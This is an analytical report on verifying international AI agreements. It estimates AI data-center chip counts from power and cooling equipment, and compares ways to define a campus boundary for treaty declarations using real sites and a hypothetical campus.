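The power equipment on a campus can give a good estimate of its power demand or a very misleading one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a building at Abilene needs about 147 MW in all, including cooling and losses. Eight such buildings would need 1,176 MW, close to the 1,200 MW that the two substations can carry. Adding the gas plant's output would overstate the demand, because the turbines and the grid supply the same halls.

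An analyst who looked only for a grid connection at Colossus 2 would have missed the campus's entire power supply. Permits would have helped little, because Mississippi's environmental regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permitting for up to a year. In April 2026 civil-rights and environmental groups sued xAI, believing it had 33 turbines. The regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. Part of the increase was real, because xAI was still adding turbines. The permit that the state had issued in March left out the turbines on site and covered 41 permanent generators, none of which xAI had installed by then.

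More campuses may resemble Colossus 2 in the future. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) surveyed more than 350 announced projects of over 100 MW and found that the developers of the largest projects intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Other developers plan to combine grid power with smaller on-site generators.

Cooling equipment is often a better guide, because almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Water consumption is less reliable because not every campus cools by evaporation. A campus that depends on cooling towers needs a steady supply of water and somewhere to treat it, but Abilene and Colossus 2 use air-cooled equipment, so an analyst could learn little about their computing from a water bill.

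Warehouses and tents deserve more attention on an AI data-center campus than at a reactor. One of the Colossus 2 buildings was a logistics warehouse before xAI bought it. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's description of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio as a combination of weatherproof tents, colocation facilities (where an operator rents space to other companies) and Meta's ordinary buildings. The IAEA's rule of thumb lets a state omit a tent that stands for less than a year, which at Prometheus could mean omitting a working data hall.

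A building's appearance does not show who its tenant is. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2,100 MW but dropped the idea, and Microsoft has since arranged with Crusoe to take the adjacent site. That site's capacity is 900 MW according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* and 700 MW according to Lockwood's *AI datacenters*. On a satellite image, the two companies' halls will look like one campus. At Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI business shares the chips with Anthropic and Cursor, an AI coding company, so even the owner's name would not identify everyone using the computers. Anthropic has rented about 325,000 GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator, across the two Colossus sites.

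### From megawatts to chips

The usual estimate takes two divisions:

IT power = supply power ÷ overhead factor

Number of accelerators = IT power ÷ power per accelerator

The overhead factor covers cooling, electrical losses and lighting. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site. These factors describe peak conditions. A company's annual average should be somewhat lower, since cooling uses the most power on hot days.

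If a hall and its cooling plant can together draw 100 MW, the computers get 83.3 MW when total power is 1.2 times the computers' power, and 71.4 MW when it is 1.4 times.

The power per accelerator has to include the power used by the processors, memory and network switches that work with it. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 MW for a unit of eight GB200 racks, which hold 576 GPUs, or 2.08 kilowatts (kW) per GPU.

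On that figure the hall could hold 40,000 GPUs, or about 34,300 with the higher overhead.

Other sources give similar or lower counts. In a filing quoted by Epoch AI, SpaceX reports about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first Colossus 2 cluster, or 1.91 kW per processor. Epoch AI interprets this power figure as covering only the servers and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. For NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system, Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* gives about 190 or 230 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs, depending on the power setting. The table adds the same 14 percent to the SpaceX and Vera Rubin figures.

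| Hardware | kW per GPU | GPUs at overhead 1.2 | GPUs at overhead 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, NVIDIA's figure | 2.08 | 40,000 | 34,300 |
| GB200, SpaceX's figure | 2.18 | 38,300 | 32,800 |
| GB300, SpaceX's figure | 2.28 | 36,500 | 31,300 |
| Vera Rubin, lower setting | 3.01 | 27,700 | 23,700 |
| Vera Rubin, higher setting | 3.64 | 22,900 | 19,600 |

A planning figure from the server maker Supermicro falls in the same range. Its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 MW to each block of 1,152 GPUs, or about 23,000 GPUs per 100 MW. The method also works for Building 1 at Abilene, where dividing 147 MW by an overhead of 1.4 and by 2.08 kW per GPU gives about 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI also estimates 50,000, but some of its power figures for Abilene come from chip counts, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

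The result is much less certain if the analyst has to infer the power from images. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For the 40,000 GB200s, that gives a range of about 29,000 to 56,000. If the analyst doesn't know the chip generation either, the lower end falls to about 16,000. An electricity meter on the hall would remove most of the error in the power estimate but none of the uncertainty about the chip generation.

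The power a company reports also depends on which equipment it counts. For the first Colossus 2 cluster, the company could honestly report 210 MW for the servers alone, 239 MW with the other computing equipment, or about 335 MW with cooling and losses, assuming total power is 1.4 times computing power.

Computing capacity depends on the type of chips as well as their number, so analysts often convert chip counts into H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA's older H100 chips that would give the same performance. By Epoch AI's estimates, Abilene has about 1,019,000 H100 equivalents on 824 MW. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has fewer on more power, about 818,000 on 1,037 MW, because it uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of revisions, records that in November 2026 the group cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000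 H100 equivalents after changing its view of which chips were there. The power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW.

### Capacity estimates from images and permits

Epoch AI finds campuses through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Its researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. While studying Prometheus, they found nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

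To estimate IT power, analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products estimates cooling capacity from these features. The analysts then divide that capacity by a factor that accounts for heat from sources other than the computers. When they know the number and type of chips, they use those instead, which they consider more reliable. Permits can show plans that are not yet visible on site. For example, an air-quality permit gives the number and size of the diesel generators, although on the largest campuses backup generators increasingly cover less than the full load.

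The group checks these estimates against each other. For Abilene it had six estimates of the total power of one building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Where the researchers had another reference value, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because they had tuned it partly on the same reference data.

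Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, they estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Some halls have no visible cooling units. Amazon cools New Carlisle directly with air, without external equipment, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on roofs, generators, permits and chip figures. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, or later if the generators look unfinished. It judged buildings 1 to 7 operational by June 2025. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running at the site, which was consistent with that judgment. Epoch AI had no such confirmation for the next 11 buildings. It estimates that 18 buildings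 were operating in October 2026 and expects 14 more in 2028.

Finished buildings can also stand idle. At Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, but few cars were parked beside them, and a month later Oracle reported only 200 MW in operation. Epoch AI dated the start of operations in the two buildings to late May.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first at about 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 second at about 946 MW and Abilene third at about 824 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved it to first place. The 300 MW increase is nearly the capacity of three Abilene buildings. These figures are for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that. An operator can also divide a campus among many jobs.

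Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It misses many sites under 100 MW and covers the United States best; permits elsewhere may be hard to find or absent. The researchers often cannot tell who uses a campus, and mark some owners and users as speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which would matter to an inspectorate training its own analysts. Most of these companies have no strong reason to hide their campuses, and many advertise them. A government that wanted to conceal one could put the cooling indoors or spread the halls among ordinary factories, which would probably make the database's errors larger.

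### Services that can be far away

A campus's chillers stand beside the halls because pumping cooling water over long distances is expensive, and its substation has to be near enough to feed the buildings at a usable voltage. The power stations can be hundreds of kilometres away. Colossus 1 gets up to 300 MW from the public grid, and part of Abilene's electricity comes from wind farms in the region. A town's waterworks or sewage plant can also serve a campus from a distance, along with thousands of homes. The IAEA does not count such ordinary off-site utilities as part of a nuclear site.

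The Southaven turbines are a harder case because they are on a separate property in a different state from the main hall, but exist to power Colossus 2. In May 2026, xAI stated that its data centers could not function without them. Their output is one of the best clues to how much computing the halls can support.

The most distant installation supporting a campus can be another campus. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts roughly 700 miles apart. TechInformed reports that Microsoft had added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year for its dedicated AI network. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, described "a network of sites supporting that one job", meaning the training of a single AI model, in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

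Distance limits how closely such sites can work together. Light takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through glass fibre, and a reply takes as long again. Chips in the same hall can exchange data in a small fraction of that time. Engineers therefore have to arrange the work so that the two campuses wait for each other less often. They can also give each campus a different task. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists several kinds of work that now go into a model, including initial training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, and describes a network that moves such work between sites to keep the GPUs busy.

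These are Microsoft's own descriptions, and they do not show how much of any particular model it has trained across both campuses. But if the network works as described, Microsoft can change what a campus contributes to a training run without altering a building, and satellite images from before and after the change would show no difference.

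## Where the boundary of a data-center campus could be drawn

One company may own a data center while a second runs the chips and a third supplies electricity from its own land, so an agreement requiring states to describe AI campuses would need a rule for which buildings belong together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. The draft treaty defines the groups of chips that a state must declare, but not the facilities that contain them.

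Some existing laws go further, because energy reporting and air-pollution permits also depend on what counts as one installation. The five rules below draw on these laws and on the Additional Protocol. The choice of rules, the campus used to test them and the sample wording at the end are illustrations that no government has proposed.

### A campus to test the rules on

Larkfield, a hypothetical campus, has four halls that can each draw 100 MW, including cooling. Its operator runs the chips in Halls 1 to 3 as one network. The operator leases Hall 4 to another AI company, which brought its own chips and has no direct data link to the other halls. Hall 5, planned at the same size, has walls and a roof but no equipment yet. One security fence encloses all five halls, a cooling plant and a 300 MW substation.

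Four more places might or might not belong to Larkfield:

- A power company owns 200 MW of gas turbines across a public road and sells all their output to the campus.
- The operator's office annex stands on its land but outside the fence, and takes its electricity from the town grid. The annex has a server room with about 100 accelerators, from which engineers schedule work in Halls 1 to 3 over a fast link.
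- A former data hall next to the fence now belongs to a logistics firm, which stores parcels there. The operator has disconnected the heavy cable from the substation but left it in the ground.
- Eastmoor, the operator's second campus, is 40 km away. It has 200 MW of halls, its own grid supply and a dedicated fibre link to Larkfield.

Drawing the boundary to exclude the turbines could hide 100 MW of Larkfield's power use. Without the turbines, the campus has a 300 MW supply for four halls that need 400 MW. If the operator declared 75 MW for each hall, declared supply and demand would match. The undeclared 100 MW could run about 40,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

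### The fence or the property line

A fence is the easiest boundary to check, because an analyst can see it from above and an inspector can walk along it. Larkfield's fence encloses the five halls, the substation and the cooling plant. The property line also encloses the annex, but the turbines are outside both boundaries.

An operator can move a fence in a few days. It could run one between Halls 3 and 4, or sell a strip of land, without changing how the campus works. If the fence set the boundary, Colossus 2, with its converted buildings in two US states, would be several sites, and a business park with a single fence around the data centers of ten unrelated companies would be one.

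The European Union treats a data-center campus as a group of separate data centers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report energy use, floor area and other figures for each data center whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW. The regulation's preamble describes a campus as a facility that houses more than one data center, and the operator of each must report separately. One data center can consist of several buildings, but an operator must file a separate report for each physical location.

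At Larkfield, Halls 1 to 3 would probably be one data center made up of a group of structures. Who reports Hall 4 depends on the lease. If the tenant only buys space, power and cooling, it is a colocation customer, and Larkfield's operator reports the hall. If the tenant manages the whole building, it reports the hall as its own data center. The annex's server room is below 500 kW. For a larger one, the operator would count the floor area of the room and its supporting equipment, but not the offices.

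This works for energy statistics, but inspectors would need more. The regulation requires a location only down to the municipality, and no map. The operator also has a good deal of say in how many data centers it reports. According to the European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the European database on data centres* (2024), national authorities can give each operator a number and let it number its own data centers.

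The same database gives every data center an identifier that stays with the physical place when its name or operator changes, a feature worth copying. If the former hall at Larkfield had kept such an identifier after the sale, an analyst could still trace the hall.

### Common ownership or control

A rule based on ownership would cover the annex but not the turbines. It would also cover Eastmoor and, without a distance limit, every other data center the operator owns worldwide. A rule based on control would treat Hall 4 differently, because the operator owns the building but the tenant decides what the chips do. A company could avoid either rule by transferring a building to another firm, unless the rule also covered subsidiaries.

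American air-permit law treats polluting activities as a single source only if they belong to the same industrial group, are under common control and stand on "contiguous or adjacent" properties. The grouping matters to companies because a larger source faces stricter rules.

The law gives no general distance for "adjacent". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated Summit Petroleum's gas plant in Michigan and its roughly 100 wells, spread over some 43 square miles, as adjacent because they depended on each other. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers to physical closeness and that a working relationship could not make distant properties adjacent. In 2019 the EPA adopted this reading for all industries except oil and gas, where a 2016 rule already treated sites that share equipment as adjacent if they were within a quarter of a mile of each other.

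Larkfield's turbines would pass the adjacency test, since only a public road separates them from the halls. They would probably fail the control test. The EPA said in 2018 that a company controls a source if it can dictate decisions that affect the source's compliance with pollution rules, and a customer who only buys electricity cannot do that.

### The turbines at Southaven

xAI's turbines are a real example of power equipment that one company uses and another owns on paper. In July 2025 MZX Tech, a wholly owned xAI subsidiary, bought the land in Southaven, Mississippi, where the turbines for Colossus 2 stand. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil-rights organisation filed in federal court on 14 April, lists 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. It alleges that the two companies installed them between August and December 2025 without the permits that the Clean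 Air Act requires.

The NAACP sued xAI as well as its subsidiary MZX Tech, so it had to explain why xAI was an operator of a plant it did not directly own. Its evidence is mostly correspondence. In July 2025 xAI's vice president of operations wrote to the Mississippi regulator about "our plans to build energy resources at our property". He was also a corporate officer of MZX Tech and could sign its air-permit documents. If the allegation is right, the same person was making decisions for both companies.

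The legal argument so far has been about whether the turbines are mobile, as Mississippi assumed when it applied its one-year exemption for trailer-mounted equipment. The NAACP replied that the companies had laid concrete pads and installed transformers, gas lines and three-storey exhaust controls. It also cited a federal standard under which a turbine can be stationary even if it is mounted on a vehicle.

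Judge Debra Brown agreed on 30 October 2026 that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). In the same order, she rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP had no standing and that such citizen suits are unconstitutional. Eleven days earlier, she had refused the US Justice Department's request to end the case, Jones (2026) reports in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

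Nobody in the case disputes that the turbines are meant to power the data center. When Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, an xAI representative called the planned 1.2 gigawatts "our supercomputer's primary source" of power, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. But the court did not need to decide whether the plant and the data center were one installation, because a new source needs the strictest kind of permit if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, and the NAACP estimates about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides from the turbines alone.

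A treaty on AI therefore could not rely on pollution law to decide whether turbines belong to a data center. Permit officials look at emissions, and the same turbines would need the same permit if they supplied a steelworks. A treaty would have to base that decision on who uses the electricity. It should also apply regardless of whether equipment is on wheels or who holds the permit. Mississippi issued the permit for the 41 turbines to MZX Tech, so an analyst who searched only for xAI could miss it.

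### The connected computing cluster

A rule could also define the boundary by network connections instead of buildings. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The order's interim definition covered machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

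The order's computing threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, each of which performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At the density that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, a 100 MW hall would hold roughly 88,000 to 103,000 H100 equivalents, depending on how much power its cooling uses, so one hall at Larkfield could fall on either side of the threshold. Halls 1 to 3 together would clearly exceed it if the three buildings counted as "a single datacenter", a term the order did not define.

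An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the order did not specify a precision, so 50,000 chips might have been enough. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the unit as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

Their draft sets a far lower threshold. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more than 16 H100 equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the order required all of its conditions to be met. The 100 accelerators in Larkfield's annex would qualify on their own. If Eastmoor's fibre carried more than 25 gigabits per second, both campuses would be part of one cluster.

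Scher and colleagues justify the limit of 16 H100s by how long illegal training would take. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, above which their draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would own that many by accident. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and say the limit might have to drop to eight. They also expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

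Of the five rules, only a cluster rule covers both campuses when an operator trains a model across them. But engineers can change a network much faster than builders can change a campus. They could cut the link between Halls 2 and 3 an hour before a visit and restore it afterwards, with no change visible from outside. Distance would do little to prevent reconnection, since light crosses 40 km of fibre in about 0.2 milliseconds.

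The rule also leaves out buildings and equipment that help an inspector judge a chip count. Hall 5 would not be declared until it had chips, and the substation, turbines and cooling plant would never be declared. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring clusters to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit, and by asking states to keep other computers out of those facilities where possible. But a state could still declare one room as the facility and leave out the building around it.

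The chips may be better for deciding whether a place needs a declaration than for deciding how far it extends.

### Shared power and cooling

A rule based on supply would treat everything on the same dedicated power or cooling equipment as one campus. It works well for the Larkfield turbines. All their electricity goes to the halls, so their owner and the road do not matter. Hall 4 would also be part of the campus because it shares the supply, whatever the terms of the lease.

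A rule that defines the site by its power connections needs the word "dedicated", or a similar one. A public grid connects a data center to most of the houses in its region, and an agreement cannot treat them all as one site. The agreement would need a further rule for a turbine plant that sold 60 percent of its output to the campus and the rest to the town, perhaps one that counts the plant as part of the site if the campus takes most of the power.

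U.S. policy already measures AI facilities by their electricity demand. A July 2025 White House order meant to speed up construction defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. It lists energy infrastructure, such as transmission lines, separately among the things these projects depend on, so the order covers power equipment without counting it as part of the data center. Under this definition, whether a facility qualifies can depend on how officials group its buildings. A hall at Larkfield that needed exactly 100 MW would not qualify on its own, but the whole campus would, because it would need four times that much.

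Operators could respond by giving each hall its own turbines and chillers, and Larkfield would then count as four campuses. They would lose spare capacity, since halls on a common supply can share backup units. At Abilene, though, the chillers already stand beside individual halls, so splitting the cooling would involve no such loss.

The rule would leave out Hall 5 until someone connected it. It would also leave out the annex, because the town grid powers it, even though the engineers there decide what the chips in three halls do.

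### An adapted Article 18.b

The last option follows the Additional Protocol. The state would delimit an area around its data halls and would have to include co-located installations that provide or use essential services. The Protocol's list of services would need to be replaced, because hot cells and waste stores have no equivalent on a campus. A reasonable list would cover dedicated power, cooling, the network between chips, storage and repair of racks, and computers that control the halls.

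The IAEA treats computing as a possible essential service of a nuclear site, so Larkfield's annex would belong to the campus. The turbines would too, because they are nearby and serve no other customer. Ordinary public utilities further away stay outside the boundary, as they do for a reactor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent by defining a plant site as a local group of plants under one operational control, including common infrastructure such as utilities, warehouses, offices and research laboratories.

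The table applies the five rules to Larkfield, with the property line standing for the first.

| Part of the campus | Property line | Ownership or control | Connected cluster | Shared power and cooling | Adapted Article 18.b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halls 1 to 3 | In | In | In | In | In |
| Hall 4, leased out | In | In by ownership, out by control | Out, as a separate cluster | In | In |
| Hall 5, under construction | In | In | Out until it has chips | Out until it has power | In |
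| Substation and cooling plant | In | In | Out | In | In |
| Turbines across the road | Out | Out | Out | In | In |
| Office annex | In, but outside the fence | In | Server room only | Out | In |
| Former hall, sold | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out, but open to questions |
| Eastmoor, 40 km away | Out | In | In | Out | Out, as a site of its own |

The adapted rule gives the most useful answers here, but the test favours it because the rule borrows from the other four. A government would apply the rule, and one that wanted to leave out the turbines could argue that the campus did not strictly need them because it also had a grid supply. The nuclear definition has the same weakness, but the weakness matters more for a campus if inspectors rely on the power supply to check the declared computing.

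The rule does not solve the problem of distance either, since electricity and data can come from far away. Adding every distant wind farm and fibre partner to the campus would make its area meaningless. It seems better to list such places as linked installations. Larkfield's declaration would then name Eastmoor and describe the fibre between them. Eastmoor is large enough to need its own declaration, so it would have a separate map.

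### Who would draw the line

Under the nuclear model, the state draws the boundary. For AI, the state would depend heavily on companies, because private firms own most of the large campuses in the United States and only they know which cables are live. The state would still be responsible for the boundary, so it would need a law letting its officials demand the information from owners, tenants and power suppliers. Larkfield's operator has no right to see inside Hall 4's racks, but a national authority could ask the tenant directly.

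In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state proposes the first boundary by marking on a map the area it wants inspected in another member state. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires this requested perimeter to run at least 10 metres outside any building and not to cut through an existing security enclosure. The host country can propose an alternative, and the two sides then have a fixed time to agree.

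| Hours after inspectors reach the country | Latest point for each step at an undeclared place |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the requested area |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The host has taken the inspectors to the perimeter it accepted or proposed |
| 108 | The host gives access inside the requested perimeter |

If the host and the inspectors still disagree 72 hours after reaching the place, the host's proposed perimeter becomes final. That perimeter must include the whole requested area, so the host can only enlarge it. The host might do this to keep the inspectors' first activities farther from a sensitive building. It must still give access within the area originally requested, although it may negotiate how much inspectors see, citing national security or constitutional rights.

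Inspections move faster at declared facilities. If the requested area lies inside the declared perimeter, the declared perimeter is final unless the host agrees to a smaller one. Inspectors must reach it within 24 hours of entering the country, and at most kinds of facility they must get in within three hours after that. They can therefore enter a declared building after about 27 hours, compared with up to 108 for an undeclared one. This gives governments an incentive to draw the perimeter tightly, as under the Additional Protocol.

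Those 108 hours would matter in an AI agreement. A hall with 40,000 GB200 chips has about 560 racks. The host also gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location before the inspectors arrive, so it would have to remove almost five racks an hour, day and night, to empty the hall in time. The trucks would probably appear on a satellite image or in the vehicle records, although the host can keep those records itself until inspectors reach the perimeter. A perimeter can help keep hardware in place, but it can't prevent an operator from stopping a forbidden training run and deleting the files in minutes.

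*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called using a challenge inspection "uncharted territory". At the time, no state had ever requested one. The timetable is carefully worked out, but there is little practical experience with it. States may have been reluctant to accuse each other openly, or afraid that an inspection would find nothing.

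Countries might find it harder to agree on voting rules for AI inspections than on the perimeter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the convention's, but require approval by consensus from their own Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Under that wording, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

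A workable approach would let each state draw the boundary for its regular declaration, because it knows the campus better. Where the inspecting side has a specific suspicion, it would draw the boundary itself, because it has no reason to leave out a building the state might not want inspected.

### Sample wording

The following text is an illustration, based on the adapted Article 18.b. The numbers are guesses that negotiators would have to test.

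1. "Data hall" means a building or room that houses accelerators, or that someone is constructing or equipping to house them.
2. "Campus" means the area that the State delimits around one or more data halls with a total rated IT power of at least 10 MW, or with accelerators equal to at least 10,000 H100s. The State shall count data halls together if they are within 5 km of each other and share a fence, an operator, a dedicated power or cooling supply, or a direct data link. Ownership and leases make no difference.
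3. The campus shall include all installations within 5 km of these data halls that provide essential services to them. Essential services are power supply, whether the equipment is fixed or mobile; cooling; the network between accelerators; storage and repair of accelerators; and computing that controls the data halls. A public utility that mainly serves other customers is not part of the campus.
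4. The State shall list separately any installation farther away that serves the campus through a dedicated power line or data link.
5. A former data hall remains part of the campus until the State shows that it contains no accelerators and that its power and cooling supplies are disconnected.
6. The inspectorate may ask about any building outside the campus that it considers might be functionally related to it. Within 14 days, the State shall make every reasonable effort to identify the occupant and describe the building's size, use and electricity supply.
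7. If the State and the inspectorate agree that a building meets the conditions in paragraph 3, the State shall include it within 30 days.

The 10 MW threshold is 20 times the EU's threshold for energy reporting and a tenth of the threshold in the White House order. At Abilene's density, 10 MW of IT power corresponds to about 12,000 H100 equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100 equivalents. If the threshold were much lower, compliance could not easily be checked from outside. Their limit of 16 H100 equivalents would cover far more sites, but it belongs to a treaty that also bans training above a set amount of compute and tracks individual chips.

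Paragraph 2 includes a chip count because newer chips do more work with each megawatt, so a limit in megawatts alone would allow more computing each year. The paragraph uses rated power, which the EU defines as the maximum load that a data center's power and cooling systems can support, so a half-empty hall would count in full. A threshold based on what a data center can do would be harder to apply. A January 2025 executive order, since revoked, defined a "frontier AI data center" as one that could develop a model close to the state of the art within a reasonable time, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains. Inspectors could not measure that, and the threshold would move as models improved.

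Distance cannot be the only test for counting halls together. Data centers in Northern Virginia stand so close to one another that a 5 km rule alone could group dozens of companies into one campus. Also requiring a shared fence, operator, supply or data link prevents this, but companies could evade that requirement. Two friendly companies could each build a 9 MW hall on opposite sides of a street and lay a cable between them later. The halls would then count as one campus, but only the companies might know about the cable.

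An operator could also put its turbines 5.1 km from its nearest hall. They would then appear in the list under paragraph 4, so the inspectorate would still know about them but might not have the same access. The Southaven turbines would also be on that list if they were more than 5 km from every Colossus 2 hall.

Paragraph 6 follows Article 2.b.(ii) of the Additional Protocol, but adds a deadline and a question about electricity. For the parcel warehouse at Larkfield, the logistics firm's electricity bills would be more informative than a description of its business. A warehouse needs power for lights, doors and perhaps some conveyor belts. If this one drew 40 MW, the inspectorate would have good reason to ask what else was in the building.

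## A sample campus declaration and how inspectors would use it

The definition of a campus determines which buildings a state must describe, but not what it must write about them. Published plans for AI agreements give little guidance on this, because most of them call for governments to list chips. The declaration below adapts the IAEA's form to Larkfield, the invented campus. No government has proposed such a form for AI campuses.

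### Proposals that list chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets out an early scheme in which states would report the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their most advanced AI chips to an international organisation. States would also keep data-center-quality chips in factories, data centers, storage sites or elimination facilities, except during time-limited moves between these places. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how inspectors at a declared data center could compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, check that total computing power was below the agreed limit, and look for chip models that the agreement did not allow. The paper's precedent is New START, a nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year.

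*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspections of this kind as technically feasible today but politically difficult. In its low-tech version, countries report which data centers house AI chips and keep a registry of the chips, and inspectors check that a random sample of the registered chips is present. Security cameras could cover the time between visits.

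Scher and colleagues include a similar list in their draft treaty. Each state would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, quantity and identifiers of the chips and the connections between them. A state would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a central technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until that body had certified their destruction.

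*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. The comparison has no category for building-by-building descriptions. The closest idea is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, including during construction, so that nobody can build hidden rooms for undeclared chips. But they class this as a supplementary measure, and they think such measures either cover too little or would clearly fail against a state determined to get around them.

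That is a fair judgement of a building description used alone. A chip register has a different weakness, because with it inspectors can check the chips a state has listed but learn little about those it has left out. A site declaration with power figures would let them estimate, independently of the register, how many chips a campus could run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, and it includes many data centers without AI chips. The upper figure is close to the number of facilities and other locations where the IAEA carried out checks in 2024.

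### The declaration for Larkfield

Suppose that Larkfield's operator has refitted the four working halls with newer hardware and enlarged the substation from 300 to 500 MW. The computers in each hall can now draw 100 MW, and cooling and electrical losses bring this to 125 MW. The gas turbines across the road can still supply 200 MW. The state sends the inspectorate a map and these entries:

| Map ref. | Use | Floor area (m²) | IT power (MW) | Cooling (MW of heat) | Occupant | Status | Previous use | Managed access |
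|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Data hall | 40,000 | 100 | 110 | Operator | In use | None | Yes |
| L-2 | Data hall | 40,000 | 100 | 110 | Operator | In use | None | Yes |
| L-3 | Data hall | 40,000 | 100 | 110 | Operator | In use | None | Yes |
| L-4 | Data hall | 40,000 | 100 | 110 | Tenant A | In use | None | Yes |
| L-5 | Data hall | 40,000 | 100, planned | 110, planned | Operator | Shell, no equipment | None | No |
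| L-6 | Cooling plant | 12,000 | None | 550 | Operator | In use | None | No |
| L-7 | Substation, 500 MW | 15,000 | None | None | Operator | In use | None | No |
| L-8 | Gas turbines, 200 MW | 9,000 | None | None | Power company | In use | Car park | No |
| L-9 | Offices and server room | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Operator | In use | None | Yes |
| L-10 | Rack store and repair shop | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Operator | In use | Test data hall, 4 MW, until 2024 | No |
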